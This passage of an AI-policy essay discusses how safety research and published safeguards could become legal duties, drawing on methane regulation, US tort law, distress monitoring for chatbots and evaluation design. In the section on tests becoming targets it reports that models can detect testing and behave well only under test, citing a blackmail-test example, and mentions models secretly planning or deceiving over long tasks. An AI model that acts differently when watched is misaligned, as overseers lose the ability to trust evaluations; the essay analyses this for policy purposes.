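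One of the three main opportunities he sees for AI is standard evaluations. The EU requires developers to test their models with state-of-the-art methods, but unless outsiders can repeat the tests, developers largely decide how to measure their own products. *Position* (2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly calls for research to close the gap between the techniques that regulation assumes and those that exist.

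Alignment research could also help raise standards by reducing the labor that oversight requires. METR, which measures what AI agents can do unaided, often spends person-months on a single evaluation suite. People must attempt the same tasks for comparison, researchers must run many trials, and someone must read the results to find out why an agent succeeded or failed. Suppose a suite takes six person-months and a regulator wants five new ones for each of twenty models a year. That is 600 person-months, or fifty people working full time. If better tools cut the work to a week per suite, two people could do it. Transluce's tool, Docent, speeds up the analysis, and Steinhardt reports that it has become cheaper and better with use, though he gives no figures.

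The last is confidential auditing. Companies don't want to hand their model weights or logs to outsiders. An auditor could instead run a program on them inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that releases only the results. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove facts about how it trained a model without revealing the details.

Steinhardt's organisation builds such tools, and his essay ends by inviting readers to join it or others like it, so he has a stake in its conclusion. He is also too dismissive of work inside companies. Anthropic's own researchers developed the cheap weapons classifier, and because they published its cost and test results, a plaintiff suing a rival company can use them. If they had kept the work private, it would have had little legal effect.

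### Whether methane imaging changed the law

The methane example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024), which limits methane emissions in the energy sector. Steinhardt's description of it as requiring "satellite-verified standards" for imports overstates the role of satellites. The European Parliament's *Methane emissions reduction in the energy sector* lists a global monitoring tool separately from the duties on importers. From January 2027, according to Linklaters' *EU Methane Regulation*, importers must show that foreign producers measure and report their emissions to an equivalent standard. Maximum values follow in August 2030. The industry group FuelsEurope quotes a passage that lists independent third-party verification as one way to show equivalence.

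The European Commission also recommended in July that member states suspend the penalties from 2027 to 2029, because conflict in the Middle East had made oil and gas scarce (*Commission provides clarity on how to effectively implement EU rules*, 2026). Most member states had not set up penalties anyway. The duties remain in force, but Munster and Starcevic (2026), in *EU to delay fines for oil and gas sector's methane emissions*, called the planned delay "a major concession to the oil and gas industry".

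Steinhardt also writes that companies now repair major leaks within days of detection, which may be true of some. The United Nations sends governments and companies free satellite alerts about large leaks. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, by the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, reports that only around 12% of these alerts received any response in 2025. The IEA suggests allowing thirty days to deal with even the most urgent cases, and calls its timetable ambitious.

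Cost doesn't explain very well why most major methane leak alerts are ignored. The alerts are free, and stopping a leak can leave a company with more gas to sell. Lennon (2025) reports in *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* that the UN's environment programme ranks methane cuts among the best-value measures against near-term warming. The IEA recommends that governments give officials clear legal power to make operators respond, as people who want the legal demand to come first would expect.

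Some evidence also supports Steinhardt. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (2025) reports that the response rate had been only 1% a year earlier. The Chemical Engineer's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023* (2026) reports that 41 sources in eleven countries have stopped leaking, after releasing about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. FuelsEurope argues that the EU can't set meaningful maximum values until it has reliable data from most exporters. An industry that wants to delay a limit has reason to ask for more data, but the EU does need some data to choose one. Better measurement of AI models could likewise make a rule possible without ensuring that anyone enforces it.

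### Publicising safeguards

Courts can raise safety standards without a regulator. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains how existing American law applies to AI developers. The advice in its key findings, which *AI Liability* (2024) reprints, is that people who care about safety should develop new safety procedures, use and publicise them, and get industry bodies to adopt them formally. Once many developers take a precaution, a court will usually treat failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence, unless the defendant did something comparably rigorous instead.

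A published safeguard can also help victims by providing evidence both that a precaution existed and that the danger was foreseeable. When a criminal misuses a model, most American courts ask whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen it. If several leading developers already guard against that kind of misuse, it is harder for another to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

Research on cheap safeguards may also change what companies do before anyone sues. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following best practice gives some protection against ruinous damages. A researcher who publishes a cheap safeguard gives that lawyer something specific to ask for. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make this argument, but the safeguard could still save the company money by preventing harm.

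The primer warns that states may differ widely in how they treat misuse of AI, as they have with guns. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) agrees with the primer that industry standards can strongly influence courts, but this is not independent support because Ramakrishnan co-wrote both.

### Turning safety ideas into duties

Some people in the AI safety movement who criticize strict liability want researchers to help turn good safety ideas into specific legal duties. They doubt governments competing for economic and military advantage will make developers pay for every injury. They also think very demanding duties would make developers about as careful as strict liability would.

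A common objection is that judges and legislators lack the technical knowledge to write such duties. The critics reply that American courts have already decided cases that depended on complex engineering evidence, including one about chainsaw safety, and that experts normally help write technical standards. If victims couldn't get evidence from inside a developer's company, the law could require the developer to prove that it had met its duty, as it sometimes does with airlines after accidents.

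"Developers should prevent misuse" is too vague to be a usable legal duty. A more specific duty might require any company that offers the public a model above a stated level of capability to screen every conversation for weapons questions, and to retest the screen whenever the model changes. Researchers would have to supply the measure of capability and the test for the screen. The court that found the FTC's order against LabMD too vague would probably find this duty much easier to enforce.

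### What would make research legally useful

The precedents suggest some practical advice for a researcher who wants a safeguard to become a legal requirement.

1. Choose a measure whose cost is near the point where it decides the answer. Stability control in cars was well past that point when the rule arrived, so making it cheaper would not have changed the rule.
2. Publish the full cost, including delay, staff time and false alarms, and estimate it for a small company as well as a large one. New Jersey's anaesthetists used published figures to answer hospitals that complained about the price of monitors.
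3. Repeat the result on models that other developers can use. In 1972 the EPA had to estimate how a converter tested mainly on Fords would perform on a General Motors car, and a court found that it had not shown its predictions to be reliable.
4. Attach a test with a clear pass mark. A court struck down much of the first airbag rule because the crash test was not objective enough.
5. Let everyone use the method without paying, since patents helped to turn the table-saw rule into a dispute about monopoly.
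6. Take the evidence to the people who write standards, and be willing to testify about it.

The first piece of advice is the hardest to follow because nobody knows exactly where that point is. Under Hand's formula, the hypothetical classifier is worth buying if it costs less than $50 million a year. If it costs $60 million, a researcher needs to cut the price by only 17% to make it worth buying. But if experts' estimates of the yearly chance of disaster range from 0.05% to 5%, the threshold could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $250 million. A sensible compromise is to look for measures whose cost falls within that range, and also to work on narrowing it.

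Testifying takes time and may also harm a researcher's relations with the AI industry. Many independent experts have ties to the large AI companies, and Ramakrishnan adds that academics have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A researcher who has no such ties and has reproduced a safeguard on an openly available model would be a valuable witness. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often consult, is another audience. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, as reporters for the institute's project on AI liability.

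### Distress monitoring as an example

According to Ramakrishnan, software that monitors a chatbot's conversations for signs that a user may be suicidal is readily available. Ramakrishnan thinks a victim's family should have some chance of redress if the developer left it out, though perhaps courts should set a high bar before such claims reach a jury.

False alarms probably matter more than computing costs. In the Raine case, the parents allege that OpenAI was already running its detector. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a day and 100 of them are in serious danger. A detector that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will find 90 people in danger and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for each correct one. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, there would be about 11 false alarms for each correct one.

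Whether that improvement matters legally depends on what happens after an alarm. Showing a helpline number is so small a burden that the developer might be legally required to do it at either error rate. Telephoning a parent is far more intrusive, and a jury might expect it only with the better detector. Researchers should therefore publish the error rates alongside each possible response. Ramakrishnan calls the monitoring readily available but gives no figures for the error rates or the responses.

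When several developers use a detector for users in crisis, a plaintiff can more easily prove industry custom, but other companies may find the detector hard to copy. The most useful training examples are private conversations with people in crisis, which a company can't simply publish. A researcher could train a detector on invented conversations and release it for free, but would need evidence that it works on real ones.

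The pass mark is the weakest part. In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed its mental-health testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". A test that a developer chooses can become part of its defence. A better test would have to cover long conversations and check what the chatbot does after a warning. Improving the test of detection alone wouldn't be enough, because if the parents are right that the warnings led to no action, the system could have scored well on detection and still failed to protect their son.

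The last piece of advice is easier to follow for distress monitoring than for most AI safeguards, because psychiatrists and crisis counsellors could help write a standard and testify about it, and few of them depend on AI companies for access to models. Their professional societies could set standards for chatbots, as the anaesthetists' society did for operating rooms.

### Tests that become targets

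A standard test gives developers a target other than safety. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026, in Issues in Science and Technology) cites the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start to target the measure itself. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and change their performance during it.

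AI developers may produce the same result without intending to. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and training may then reward good behaviour only under test conditions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on the blackmail test poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere.

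Gasser and co-authors propose keeping tests but using several separate measures instead of one overall score, evaluators with different incentives, and regular independent reviews of whether each test still measures the danger. Every major test would also expire unless someone confirmed that it still worked. These are good additions to the practical advice above. For example, a pass mark for distress monitoring could lapse after a year unless independent clinicians had checked it against recent cases.

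They also want oversight to specify procedures, such as who takes part in decisions and what counts as evidence of harm, rather than fixed outcomes. This is harder to reconcile with the precedents. Courts rejected the LabMD order for vagueness and the airbag test for lack of objectivity, so they might also reject a rule that requires a company to keep reviewing its own standards. One compromise is to publish the pass mark and the method of writing the questions, but keep the questions secret and replace them often. Companies would then know what they had to achieve but couldn't train on the answers.

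Even a test that companies can cheat may be better than none. Exhaust tests helped put catalytic converters in most new American cars decades before Volkswagen was found to be cheating on them. But someone has to compare test results with emissions on the road. According to Gasser and co-authors, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in March 2026 that developers and evaluators still put far more resources into testing AI systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards. A cheap way to monitor deployed models would help regulators notice when a test had stopped working.

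### Neglect of harder problems

Choosing research for its legal effect could draw people away from the problems that matter most. Someone looking for safeguards that the law could require if their cost fell a little will probably work on screens and filters, and avoid the question of how to tell whether a capable model is secretly planning something. A slightly cheaper screen could change the law within a year, while research on deception might produce nothing a court could use for a decade.

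Steinhardt would reply that the market already pays for tests of toxic language, invented facts and legal compliance, so researchers should work on subtler problems such as deceptive behaviour over long tasks. He compares this to investing in solar power before it was competitive. That is a good reason to fund such work, but it conflicts with the advice to look for measures that are nearly affordable. Both can be right if different people follow them. An engineer good at making software efficient may have little to contribute to the study of deception, and a researcher making progress on deception should not switch to classifiers just because a regulator could use them sooner.

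### Weak rules and strong ones

People who want governments to ban superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe worry instead that if a cheap screen becomes compulsory, legislators may feel they have dealt with AI and lose interest in stronger rules. They also worry that campaigners would have spent time on the weak rule that they could have spent on a strong one.

The precedents are mixed on whether a weak standard prevents a stricter one. Weak American exhaust laws in 1965 and 1967 came before the 90% cut of 1970, and the carmakers' modest promise on automatic braking came before a much stricter rule. But in the table-saw case, the industry's voluntary standard for blade guards gave opponents an argument against requiring a blade brake. A weak standard would do more damage if it also protected companies from lawsuits. Under Ball's proposal, for example, certified developers would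 escape most claims over misuse, so a certificate that required only a cheap screen could remove the pressure to do more.

*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay, gives a reason to accept light rules for now. It assumes that AI could transform society within ten years but that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and argues that governments should build the capacity to act while keeping their options open. On this view, a modest rule about screens is useful if it gives officials experience testing models and access to companies' data. A rule that companies can satisfy by filing a document would provide neither.

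### Affordable but not enough

A safeguard can be well worth its price and still leave an unacceptable danger. Suppose a cheap screen cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Any court using Hand's formula would expect the developer to install it. But over twenty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from about 18% to 10%. If people treat the screen as proof that a company is responsible, they may stop asking whether the company should run the model at all.

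If Ramakrishnan is right that a release can itself be careless, courts can use negligence law to judge whether a developer should have released a model at all. Alignment research can help by measuring the danger that remains after developers have installed the affordable safeguards. A paper reporting that a screen stops half of skilled attackers should also estimate what the other half could do. That estimate might persuade a regulator to delay a release, although the same paper would also make the screen look like good value.

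Lawsuits have a further weakness when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruinous claims after one disaster might "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive before the courts rule. Such a developer has little to lose from a second disaster, so it might not pay for even a cheap safeguard unless a regulator could stop it from releasing the next model.
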